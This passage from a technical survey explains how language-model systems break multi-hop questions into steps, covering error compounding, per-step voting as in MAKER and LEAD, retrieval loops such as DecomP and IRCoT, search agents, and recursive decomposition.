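Suppose a question takes n steps and each is correct with probability p, regardless of the others. If nothing corrects a mistake, the probability of getting all the steps right is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

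The last column of this table uses their formula with s = 0.5, rounded up.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 4 steps | Over 20 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 36% | almost 0 | 14 |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 37% | 693 |

Multi-hop questions usually take two to four steps, which limits how much errors can build up. But each step can fail at either the sub-question or the answer, so four steps have eight chances to fail. If each of the eight is right 95% of the time, the success rate is 66%. If a single pass gets 70% of such questions right, a four-step decomposition does better only if each step, sub-question and answer together, is right more than about 91% of the time (0.7 to the power of 1/4).

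Real errors aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It is too pessimistic when some mistakes don't matter. If a handler reads a 33-yard field goal as 34 yards, a 42-yard one is still the longest. Systems also recover from some mistakes. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors in systems where several AI agents work together, found that self-correction dealt with 20.3% of the errors and an agent worked around another 14.3%.

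The formula also underestimates the success rate when some questions are much harder than others. If a model gets every step right on half the questions and 90% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is 95%, and the formula gives a 36% success rate over 20 steps. The real rate is 56%, because the mistakes are concentrated in the harder half, where many fall on questions that already contain another mistake.

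Differences between steps of the same task have the opposite effect. If a model always fails the same step of a 200-step task and never fails the others, its average accuracy per step is 99.5%. The formula predicts a success rate of 37%, but the real rate is zero.

The formula overestimates accuracy when one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires almost no skill. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half the runs.

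The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the worse it performed at turn 100. Larger models performed better with long histories, but earlier mistakes still made them more likely to err. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, and deleting the history reduced the effect in the other models.

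This gives iterative decomposition an advantage that pⁿ doesn't account for. In successive prompting, the call that answers a sub-question contains only the passage, the sub-question and some correct examples, so the model can't pick up a habit of making mistakes from its earlier answers. The decomposer is less protected because its context includes every answer so far.

### Where the mistakes come from

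Dua and colleagues checked 50 wrong answers by hand from each version of their system, few-shot and fine-tuned.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a sub-question | 40% | 22% |
| Wrong sub-question | 30% | 30% |
| Type of reasoning that the synthetic examples didn't cover | 28% | 46% |

The figures add up to 98%, so one answer in each sample is unexplained. In the few-shot system, answering sub-questions caused more failures than decomposition, as Zhou and colleagues also found with least-to-most prompting. Fine-tuning cut the share of failures caused by wrong answers to sub-questions almost in half. The share caused by wrong sub-questions stayed at 30%, but the fine-tuned system made fewer mistakes overall, so it probably asked fewer wrong sub-questions.

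In the letter task, by contrast, Khot and colleagues found no decomposition errors in DecomP. Every name needs the same few steps, so the decomposer only has to copy a pattern. DROP's questions vary much more, so the decomposer has to work out what to ask.

Dua and colleagues also checked 50 correct answers from each version of successive prompting. The decomposition was wrong in 4% of the fine-tuned system's cases and 12% of the few-shot system's. A correct final answer is therefore only weak evidence that the steps before it were sound.

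Chain of thought sometimes failed where separate steps succeeded. One question asked how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half. With chain of thought, the model listed five from the whole game and then gave their number as seven. With successive prompting, it asked for the first-half field goals, got three, and counted them correctly. This is one chosen example, but it shows that a narrower question can keep the model from reading too much of the passage, and a separate counting step can prevent miscounting.

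### Voting on every step

A system can reduce these errors by answering each sub-question several times and comparing the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme test so far. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

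The MAKER system makes a separate decision for each move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the new position, which both go into the next prompt. The model doesn't need to plan because the strategy determines every move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move of another disk.

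For each move, the system collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. If each vote is correct with probability p, the chance of choosing the right answer is at least

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This assumes that the votes are independent, that p is above 0.5 and, as a worst case, that all the wrong votes agree. The chance of completing the whole task is the result raised to the power of the number of steps.

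The experiment used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, which got about 0.22% of moves wrong in preliminary tests. Applying the formula to that rate shows how quickly voting reduces errors.

| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong moves in the full puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | about 2,300 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% |

With k = 3, MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed only the first three votes.

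Small steps are essential to this method. If one call produced many moves, two answers would have to match on every move to count as the same vote, and long answers rarely do. By the researchers' cost formula, using the 0.22% error rate, asking for 1,000 moves per call would make the whole task about nine times as expensive, and asking for 10,000 would make it more than three billion times as expensive. The difficulty of matching long answers may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on whole outputs brought only marginal gains on their running-total task.

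MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, whereas Khot and colleagues used a second call to recover badly formatted math answers. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a strange format or a very long answer often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong. On one move, the model made an early mistake and then kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. Long answers were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

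One move still took 18 votes. The wrong answers all came from reading a list of disks from the wrong end, so that the largest disk on a peg seemed to be on top. Two of them proposed the same illegal move and counted as different votes only because they put the disk at different ends of the list when writing out the new position.

The researchers chose a task that ordinary code could solve easily, with a known procedure and steps of similar difficulty. Most multi-hop questions are harder to handle this way. Voting requires a way to recognize when two answers mean the same thing, and the decomposer can also make bad choices. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model propose and vote on its own decompositions of multiplication problems. With enough votes, it got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion*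 (2025), the laboratory's own account of the work, presents planning and generating ideas as the next step for the method.

### When the votes repeat the same mistake

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes lowers accuracy to 23%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of colored pieces have to swap places. They gave each model the strategy and one move per call, as in MAKER. Most moves were nearly always right, but with 12 or more pieces of each color, OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It usually chose a legal move and then wrote the new position incorrectly, leaving one piece out of a long row of identical ones. (In the Towers of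 Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes copying easier.)

Voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces of each color, but only from 0% to 16% with 12. More votes wouldn't have helped, because o4-mini kept producing the same wrong position.

Their alternative, called LEAD, first takes several ordinary votes. If these disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system chooses the next move by a vote among these longer predictions. The model may get a step right as part of a longer sequence even when it gets that step wrong in isolation. LEAD succeeded in all the runs with 11 pieces and in 56% of those with 12. It can still miss a mistake if all the first votes agree on the wrong answer.

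This complicates the case for narrow handlers. Removing context protects a model from distraction and from its earlier mistakes, but it also removes information that could expose an error. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with different moves, so mixing models in a vote is another possible remedy. Mixing could also help with factual questions, since a model that has learned the wrong successor to a president will probably give the same wrong name each time it is asked.

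A model's accuracy on one call is also a poor guide to its accuracy in a vote. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example from QQP, a dataset for testing whether models can tell if two questions mean the same thing. On one call, a mixture of three models was 0.05 points less accurate than a single model. According to the paper's estimates, the mixture was 3.13 points more accurate with three votes and 4.56 points more accurate with five. Different models are presumably less likely to make the same mistake.

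### The cost of extra calls

Single-pass prompting takes one call. Successive prompting takes two for each sub-question and one more for the final answer, so the Matt Bryant question, with three sub-questions, takes seven. A calculator can replace one of these calls. Every model call includes the passage and a new set of examples, so the system processes much of the same text repeatedly.

Nested handlers add even more calls. In the k-th letter experiment, the main decomposer takes four calls, and splitting the name and joining the letters take one each. Finding each letter takes another five, because str_pos has its own decomposer and handlers. A five-word name therefore takes 31 calls, compared with one for a chain of thought.

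The delay can grow more slowly than the number of calls. The five words don't depend on each other, so the system can process them at the same time, leaving 11 calls that must run in order. Votes can also run in parallel. But a sub-question that depends on the previous answer has to wait for that answer, which is the basic limit on the speed of iterative decomposition. Even with every vote in parallel, a chain of 1,048,575 moves at one second each would take about 12 days.

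With k = 3, MAKER needs at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so total calls grow roughly as s × ln(s). Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used each model's error rate and price to estimate the cost of a 95% chance of success.

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead required (k) | Projected cost |
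|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

Of the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but it would have been the most expensive of the four to use because it needed so many votes. The o3-mini model was slightly more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini but did not need fewer votes, and it would have cost almost three times as much. The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini instead of the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because gpt-4.1-mini's online service was more reliable. The prices date from October 2025, but the calculation works for any model whose error rate can be measured on a sample of steps.

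Correcting stubborn errors takes many more tokens. For o4-mini on Checkers Jumping with 11 pieces of each color, voting used about three times as many tokens as making one call per move, and LEAD used 12 times as many. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces, LEAD used 74 times as many.

*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) describes a rule for votes with a fixed number of calls, which stops the vote once the remaining calls can't change the winner. If the plan is to ask five times and the first three answers match, the system can skip the last two calls. The winner is always the same as in the full vote, even when the first three answers share a mistake.

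## Where the background knowledge comes from

Breaking up a question doesn't supply the facts needed to answer it. The handler that answers a sub-question, such as "Who was the first President of Namibia?", can get those facts from the model's memory, a passage supplied with the question, a searchable collection of documents or the live web. When the system searches a collection or the web, each sub-question also has to work as a search query, and its answer affects the next search.

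### Four sources of facts

In closed-book answering, the model answers from what it learned in training. This needs no search, but the model's answers can't cover anything more recent than its training data, and it may give a plausible name whether or not it learned the right one.

Successive prompting takes its facts from the passage that comes with each DROP question, so the system never has to search for anything.

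Khot and colleagues tested DecomP on open-domain questions, which come without any text, so it had to search for passages. HotpotQA has its own Wikipedia collection for this purpose. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA normally supply 20 and 10 paragraphs with each question, so the researchers pooled the paragraphs from all the questions in each dataset. The resulting collections had 139,416 paragraphs for MuSiQue and 430,225 for 2WikiMultihopQA.

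The live web is the largest source and the hardest to run experiments on. Self-ask sent sub-questions to Google Search in 2022. But search results change, and nobody outside the search company can see how it ranks them, so researchers can't repeat an experiment under the same conditions. *CAFE* (2026) describes how this problem led to two versions of one test. BrowseComp asks questions with short answers that take persistent browsing to find on the live web, while BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents.

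### Why one search misses the page

DecomP's example of an open-domain question is "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and a search on the question finds its Wikipedia page. That page names the manufacturer, Mack Rides, but not the country, which is on the Mack Rides page.

The Mack Rides page is hard to find from the original question because the two share so few words. DecomP uses the search program Elasticsearch with a standard ranking method called BM25, which scores a paragraph by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The distinctive words in this query are "Lost Gravity", which match the page about the roller coaster. Requesting more results wouldn't help much, since any other paragraph about countries and manufacturing could rank as high as the Mack Rides page.

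DecomP gets there in three steps:

1. The decomposer asks "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?" The handler searches the collection, reads the top paragraphs and returns "Mack Rides", along with the titles of the pages it found.
2. The decomposer asks "The company Mack Rides is from which country?" This search finds the Mack Rides page, and the handler returns "Germany".
3. The decomposer sends the original question to a different handler, together with the paragraphs from both searches. This handler reads everything and returns the final answer, "Germany".

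The last step bases the final answer on the evidence and not just on a chain of short answers, though the step looks redundant here.

Khot and colleagues compared this system with closed-book answering and with a single search on the original question, using 300 questions from each dataset. The two main answering models were Codex (code-davinci-002), a GPT-3 model with a longer context window than the others, and Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. A GPT-3-sized model always wrote the sub-questions, since smaller ones couldn't reliably produce the required format.

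DecomP scored well above closed-book answering in every case. It also beat the single search in every case except Codex on HotpotQA, where the two were about level. Flan-T5-XXL with DecomP sometimes matched the systems that used only Codex, so better retrieval could partly make up for a smaller model.

Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, list DecomP's F1 scores with Codex as 53.5 on HotpotQA, 70.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 30.9 on MuSiQue. Their own single-search system, also using Codex, scored 53.6, 54.8 and 29.4. The prompts and test questions differed, so the comparison is only approximate, but DecomP scored much higher on 2WikiMultihopQA and about the same on HotpotQA.

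The DecomP paper suggests that 2WikiMultihopQA suits the method because the dataset's questions follow a few predictable patterns, which a decomposer can learn from a handful of examples. HotpotQA's crowd-written questions are less regular. If this explanation is right, the HotpotQA result reflects the difficulty of writing good sub-questions and doesn't mean that a single search finds everything.

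### IRCoT: searching with a sentence of reasoning

The same paper introduced IRCoT, which works without sub-questions. It first searches with the original question. The model then writes one sentence of a chain of thought, which the system uses as its next search query. For Lost Gravity, the model can read on the roller coaster's page that Mack Rides built it and write a sentence saying so. A search with this sentence finds the Mack Rides page, and the model can then write that the company is German.

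At each step, the model receives the question, all the paragraphs found so far and the sentences it has already written. It may write several sentences at once, but the system keeps only the first, because the others were written without the results of the next search. The loop ends when the model writes "answer is" or after eight steps, and the system keeps no more than 15 paragraphs. A separate model call then uses these paragraphs to answer the question from scratch. With Codex on MuSiQue, this extra call gave an F1 of 36.5, compared with 31.5 for taking the answer from the reasoning written during the search.

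IRCoT is still effectively iterative decomposition, because each sentence in its chain of thought answers an implicit sub-question and supplies the name needed to research the next. It needs no decomposer or specialized handlers, but it uses its latest sentence as the search query, and that sentence doesn't specify what information is missing. "Mack Rides built Lost Gravity" would retrieve the company's page whether the system needed its country or its founder.

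Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues tested IRCoT on 500 questions from each of four datasets. In one of them, IIRC, each question is about a passage that leaves out some of the facts needed to answer it, which are on other Wikipedia pages. They measured recall, the percentage of the needed paragraphs that the system found.

| Codex (GPT-3) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
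| F1 without retrieval | 47.5 | 41.2 | 25.2 | 52.1 |
| F1 with one search | 53.6 | 54.8 | 29.4 | 49.8 |
| F1 with IRCoT | 60.7 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
| IRCoT's gain in recall over one search | +11.3 | +22.6 | +12.5 | +21.2 |

IRCoT improved results on HotpotQA, where DecomP did not, which supports the view that a single search misses useful pages there. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DecomP scored slightly higher than IRCoT (70.8 versus 68.0).

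On IIRC, IRCoT found many more of the right paragraphs than a single search did, but Codex's answers were no better. Codex probably had many of the facts from training already, since it scored 52.1 without any retrieval. The smaller Flan-T5-XXL, which presumably had fewer of them, gained 2.5 points on IIRC. Better retrieval therefore helps most when the model doesn't already have the facts. In the same experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model using IRCoT beat the 175-billion-parameter Codex using a single search.

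Both papers' results date from 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the Codex model they used.

### When the first name is wrong

With retrieval, an early mistake can also send later searches to the wrong pages. One MuSiQue question asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. The performer, Jane Siberry, was born in Toronto, and the castle is Casa Loma. Without retrieval, Codex instead named the band The The, gave London as its birthplace and answered "the Tower of London". Its reasoning after the first sentence made sense for the wrong performer.

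The wrong name can also be close to the right one. Another question was when the governorship ended in the city where the author of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. With one search, Codex correctly named Pope John XXIII but gave Rome as his place of death, which led to the year 1870. IRCoT found "Vatican City" and the correct year, 1952.

Searching at each step lowers the risk of such mistakes. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues checked the reasoning for 40 questions from each dataset by hand. IRCoT produced 50% fewer chains with a factual error than the single search on HotpotQA, and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultihopQA. But if the reasoning does include a wrong name, IRCoT searches for that name too. The new paragraphs will then be about the wrong person or place, and may not contradict the mistake.

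### Keeping names attached to facts

Many retrieval systems published in 2026 keep DecomP's basic loop and try to fix specific weaknesses in it. They often run on inexpensive models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so their scores don't measure what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

Systems often retrieve single sentences instead of whole passages, because a sentence is easier to match to a narrow question. But a sentence such as "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor" doesn't help much if the model can't tell who "he" is. DER-RAG, the Lee and Lim system described earlier, has a model identify the main subject of each passage in advance, then puts the subject's name in front of every sentence it retrieves from that passage.

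To test the effect of the names alone, Lee and Lim skipped the search and gave GPT-4o-mini the correct passages mixed with irrelevant ones. Splitting the passages into sentences lowered F1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the dataset. Adding the names raised it by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Splitting can therefore remove information the model needs, even when the system finds the right sentence.

The full system did well on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. These are F1 scores with GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions per dataset.

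| System | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16.6 | 32.1 | 39.4 |
| One search, whole passages | 35.3 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| One search, single sentences | 44.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| ChainRAG | 51.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| DER-RAG | 57.1 | 70.7 | 63.4 |

On MuSiQue, a single search that returns sentences, with no decomposition, achieves nearly half of DER-RAG's lead over the whole-passage search. On HotpotQA, all the systems that search have similar scores, and DER-RAG doesn't beat LongRAG, which retrieves longer pieces of text and scored 66.6. The pattern was similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. DER-RAG led clearly on the other two datasets, but ChainRAG was slightly ahead on HotpotQA.

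Lee and Lim also compared ways of writing the sub-questions while keeping the rest of a simpler system the same. This is a more direct test of whether to plan ahead.

| How the system writes sub-questions | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
| All at the start, adding missing names later | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, except for comparisons | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

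Waiting for each answer before writing the next sub-question raised scores by more than ten points on MuSiQue, but it did not help on HotpotQA and may have lowered scores slightly. Most HotpotQA questions need only two hops, which leaves less for an iterative method to improve. With 200 questions per dataset, a two-point difference could also be due to chance.

### When the answer is in the context but the model misses it

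A model can be given the right text and still answer wrongly. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) studied KET-RAG, a system that turns documents into a network of people, places and relationships and retrieves connected facts from it. On 500 questions from each of the usual three datasets, the retrieved text contained the correct answer 77% to 91% of the time, but Llama-3.3-70B answered only 35% to 78% of the questions correctly. When the smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly, the retrieved text contained the correct answer 73% to 84% of the time.

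Zarrinkia and colleagues call these reasoning failures, but the label is a little too broad because the text may contain the word "Germany" without the fact that connects it to the question. They therefore ran a stricter check that also required every linking name to be present. Coverage on MuSiQue fell from 77% to 66%, but reasoning failures remained the main cause of error in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

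Sub-questions can also help at this stage, without more searching. The researchers told the models to break the question down, answer each part from the retrieved text and combine the results, all in one call. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 67.0% to 75.6% on HotpotQA, from 23.6% to 37.0% on MuSiQue and from 31.4% to 52.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Llama-3.3-70B gained only 1.8, 3.0 and 7.6 points on the same datasets. It did better when it wrote the question as a database query, which spells out each link between facts. With this method it reached 61.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 48.8% for a plain prompt.

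Some of the improvement came from the models answering more questions. Llama-3.1-8B replied "I don't know" to 52% of MuSiQue questions with the plain prompt and 29% with sub-questions.

The amount of text is part of the problem, since KET-RAG typically retrieves about 10,000 tokens. Zarrinkia and colleagues tried cutting this to about 4,000 by keeping only facts closely linked to the names in the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cut raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 points when the model wrote a database query but lowered it by 2.9 points with the plain prompt. When they repeated the experiment on LightRAG, another system, cutting the text usually lowered accuracy. Irrelevant passages can distract a model, but a filter doesn't always identify them correctly.

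### Splitting only when one search fails

If a single search finds enough evidence, sub-questions only add time and text. *D2F-ReAG* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by trying the whole question first, much as ADaPT does for tasks. The system runs one search, and the model writes its reasoning. A second call scores that reasoning from 0 to 10 for its logic, completeness and support in the retrieved documents. If the score is above 7, the system answers. Otherwise it splits the question, answers the parts in order and stops as soon as its reasoning about the main question scores above 7.

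The tests used GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions from each dataset. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference, allowing for differences in wording. ReAct (2022), one of the comparison systems, has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searches.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 53.1% | 42.0% | 23.6% |
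| ReAct | 56.5% | 50.8% | 31.9% |
| ChainRAG | 56.6% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| LogicRAG | 62.5% | 62.6% | 36.5% |
| D2F-ReAG | 63.4% | 68.9% | 37.9% |

Li, Ruan and colleagues report their best scores across several runs, which favors their system. Its lead of about one point over LogicRAG on HotpotQA and MuSiQue is therefore weak evidence that it performs better.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the averages imply that D2F-ReAG answered about 65% of the questions without splitting them, in 9.5 seconds each, and got 71.0% right. It split the other 35%, took 73.5 seconds on each and got 65.0% right. Roughly 46 of its 69 percentage points therefore came from unsplit questions and 23 from split ones. The ordinary one-search system scored 42% overall, which suggests that D2F-ReAG would have answered most of the split questions incorrectly without splitting them. This is good evidence for splitting selectively,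 though it would be stronger if the same questions had been tested both with and without splitting.

The method relies on the model to judge its own reasoning, and the model can miss serious mistakes. One of the paper's examples asks which film's director died later, *45 Calibre Echo* or *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*. LogicRAG found a death date of 1952 for Bruce M. Mitchell, who directed the first. It found no date for Yvan Chiffre, who directed the second, and chose Mitchell's film anyway. D2F-ReAG looked for both dates and chose the correct film, but it gave 1988 as the year Mitchell died. At least one system had the wrong date, and if it was D2F-ReAG, its answer was right partly by luck.

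Splitting a question can also make the search itself worse. In *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG*, Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet (2026) tested a Llama-3.1-8B system on MuSiQue and on 80 technical documents for people who maintain software. They measured ranking with mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first relevant result is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

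On the technical documents, decomposition raised this score from 0.56 to 0.72. On MuSiQue, it lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.10 and the share of important sources found from 83% to 60%. The average response time rose from 22 to 75 seconds. Combining the results of several searches may have ranked relevant passages lower, but that wouldn't explain why the system also found fewer of them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains on MuSiQue elsewhere, and they deserve less weight. The question sets were small, as Maharjan and colleagues acknowledge, and their overall quality score for MuSiQue rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81. Still, the experiment shows that decomposition doesn't always improve a search.

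### Search agents

The systems described so far follow a loop that their designers wrote, whereas a search agent decides what to do next after each result. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines such an agent by three basic actions: search the web, open a page, or stop and answer. The agent may never write out a sub-question, but each search query serves the same purpose.

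BrowseComp-Plus has become a common test for these agents. It has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents, and answering a question requires evidence from about six documents on average. The questions are less orderly than those in HotpotQA or MuSiQue. Many combine several vague clues, such as a date, a place and part of a person's career, with no clear indication of which to look up first.

Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six models on this test in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, using the same search engine and ReAct-style loop for each. Recall here is the average percentage of answer-bearing documents that a model's searches found.

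| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Median number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |

Accuracy depended on whether a model's queries found the evidence, not on how many it sent. The most accurate model searched least, and the least accurate searched most. The best models also repeated themselves much less, while weaker ones tended to retry failed queries with slightly different wording.

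For five of the six models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of the wrong answers came on questions where the model never found a document containing the answer. Zarrinkia and colleagues, by contrast, found that most errors occurred after successful retrieval. The difference probably comes from the tests. BrowseComp-Plus is designed to make the right text hard to find, while Zarrinkia and colleagues used collections of at most 10,000 paragraphs, all taken from the test questions, which made finding it fairly easy.

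Long searches also fill the context with irrelevant text. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mostly because it ran out of context, though in many of those runs it had already found a document with the answer. Useful evidence usually turned up early or not at all. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping every run after 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each model's correct answers, assuming the models would have given the same answers when stopped.

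If the useful evidence comes early, the first search needs special care. Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Question's Gambit*, argue that an agent's first query often combines several clues and finds evidence for only some of them. The agent then forms a theory from this partial evidence and pursues it in later searches. This is a version of the wrong-first-name problem in which the agent may start with incomplete evidence instead of a false fact.

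Their solution is to plan only the first step and leave the rest to the agent. The model lists the separate clues in the question, and the system searches for each one. The system then rewrites each clue using vocabulary from the documents it finds, searches again, combines the results and ranks them against the full question. The agent receives the top-ranked documents before it does any searches of its own. The system can search for all the clues at the same time because they aren't sub-questions that need answers.

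This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 83.1% to 90.5%. The comparison system was Pi-Serini, which *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) introduced to test whether keyword search is good enough for capable models. Both systems use BM25, the ranking method DecomP used for its searches in 2022. The 7.4-point gain probably comes partly from the rewriting and the final ranking, not from decomposition alone.

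Other researchers have changed the search engine to suit the agent. IRCoT searched with a sentence of reasoning because it had no separate query. *AgentIR* (2026) trains a search model to use both the agent's query and the reasoning before it, which can clarify what a short query is meant to find. Researchers also train the agents to search, often with reinforcement learning.

Some systems divide the work among several agents. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes one in which a lead agent splits the user's question into sub-questions and gives each to a subagent. The subagents search in parallel, change their queries as they learn more, and send back summaries. Another agent combines the summaries and tries to resolve any contradictions. The overall plan is fixed at the start, but each subagent works iteratively.

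*SearchSwarm* (2026) gives its main agent more freedom to change its approach. Its prompt tells the agent to delegate any sub-task that needs several steps and do only simple ones itself. If a search finds nothing relevant, the agent should "decompose the sub-question differently" or use another tool instead of making small changes to the query. The main agent sees only each subagent's conclusions, which keeps most of the retrieved text out of its context. The prompt also tells it to treat every subagent as a colleague who is new to the investigation. Like a handler in successive prompting, a subagent needs a sub-question that makes sense without the rest of the conversation.

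## Recursive decomposition

Sometimes a sub-question is a smaller version of the main task. The system can then answer it by the same procedure, splitting it again if necessary. Programmers call this recursion, and it lets one short set of instructions handle inputs of very different sizes. Every recursive procedure needs a base case, which is an input small enough to answer without another split, or the calls would never end.

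### Reversing a list

Khot and colleagues used recursion in DecomP to reverse lists of words. For "newspaper, glasses, laptop, bottle", the decomposer has a handler split the list in half. It then sends each half to a handler called "reverse", which is the decomposer's own prompt, and gets back "glasses, newspaper" and "bottle, laptop". Another handler joins the results, with the second half first.

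The splitting stops at lists of about three words, which the model can reverse with an ordinary chain of thought ("First is laptop. Second is photo. Third is clip."). A ten-word list needs two rounds of splitting, first into fives and then into twos and threes.

The test used davinci-001, a weaker version of GPT-3 than davinci-002, which could already reverse the lists. Every prompt had the same three examples, with lists of three to five words, and the test lists had four, six, eight or ten. With an ordinary chain of thought, davinci-001 couldn't reverse lists longer than those in its examples. With recursion it did much better and came closer to davinci-002. Khot and colleagues also wrote out the whole recursive procedure as a single chain of thought, but this failed because the text became too long and convoluted. As in their k-th letter experiment, describing the procedure wasn't enough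 without separate calls to the model.

Least-to-most prompting can also build up an answer from smaller lists, but the model has to find the right earlier answers among everything in its prompt. With recursion, the model creates each smaller list when needed, and the controller returns the answer to the call that created the list.

### Recursion of Thought

A ten-word list fits easily into any context window, but the full working for a long multiplication may not. Lee and Kim designed Recursion of Thought for problems whose working is far longer than the window. They trained a model to open a new context for each sub-question, using four special tokens:

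- GO marks the start of a question.
- STOP marks the end of an answer.
- THINK takes the place of an answer and tells the controller to open a new context for the question just before it.
- TAIL replaces GO when the answer to the last sub-question will also be the answer to the whole question.

Each context has the form

X = [Q; Q₁; A₁; …; Qₙ; Aₙ; A]

Q is the question for that context and A is its answer. The pairs in between are Q's direct sub-questions and their answers. If Q₁ needs sub-questions of its own, they appear only in a different context. A base case has only Q and A.

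Lee and Kim illustrate the method with 408 + 351. The model has learned the schoolbook procedure of adding the last digits and then the rest.

1. The first context contains "GO 4 0 8 + 3 5 1 =". The model writes a sub-question, "GO 8 + 1 =", followed by THINK.
2. The controller opens a second context containing only "GO 8 + 1 =". This is a base case, so the model writes "9 STOP". The controller puts "9 STOP" in the first context in place of THINK.
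3. In the first context, the model writes "GO 4 0 + 3 5 =" and THINK.
4. In a third context, the model splits this sum into 0 + 5 and 4 + 3. The fourth and fifth contexts return 5 and 7, and the model writes "7 5 STOP".
5. The first context now contains both answers, 9 and 75. The model writes "7 5 9 STOP", which is the final answer.

When a digit must be carried, the model generates an extra sub-question. For 317 + 65, the sub-questions are 7 + 5, then 31 + 1 to add the carried digit, and then 32 + 6.

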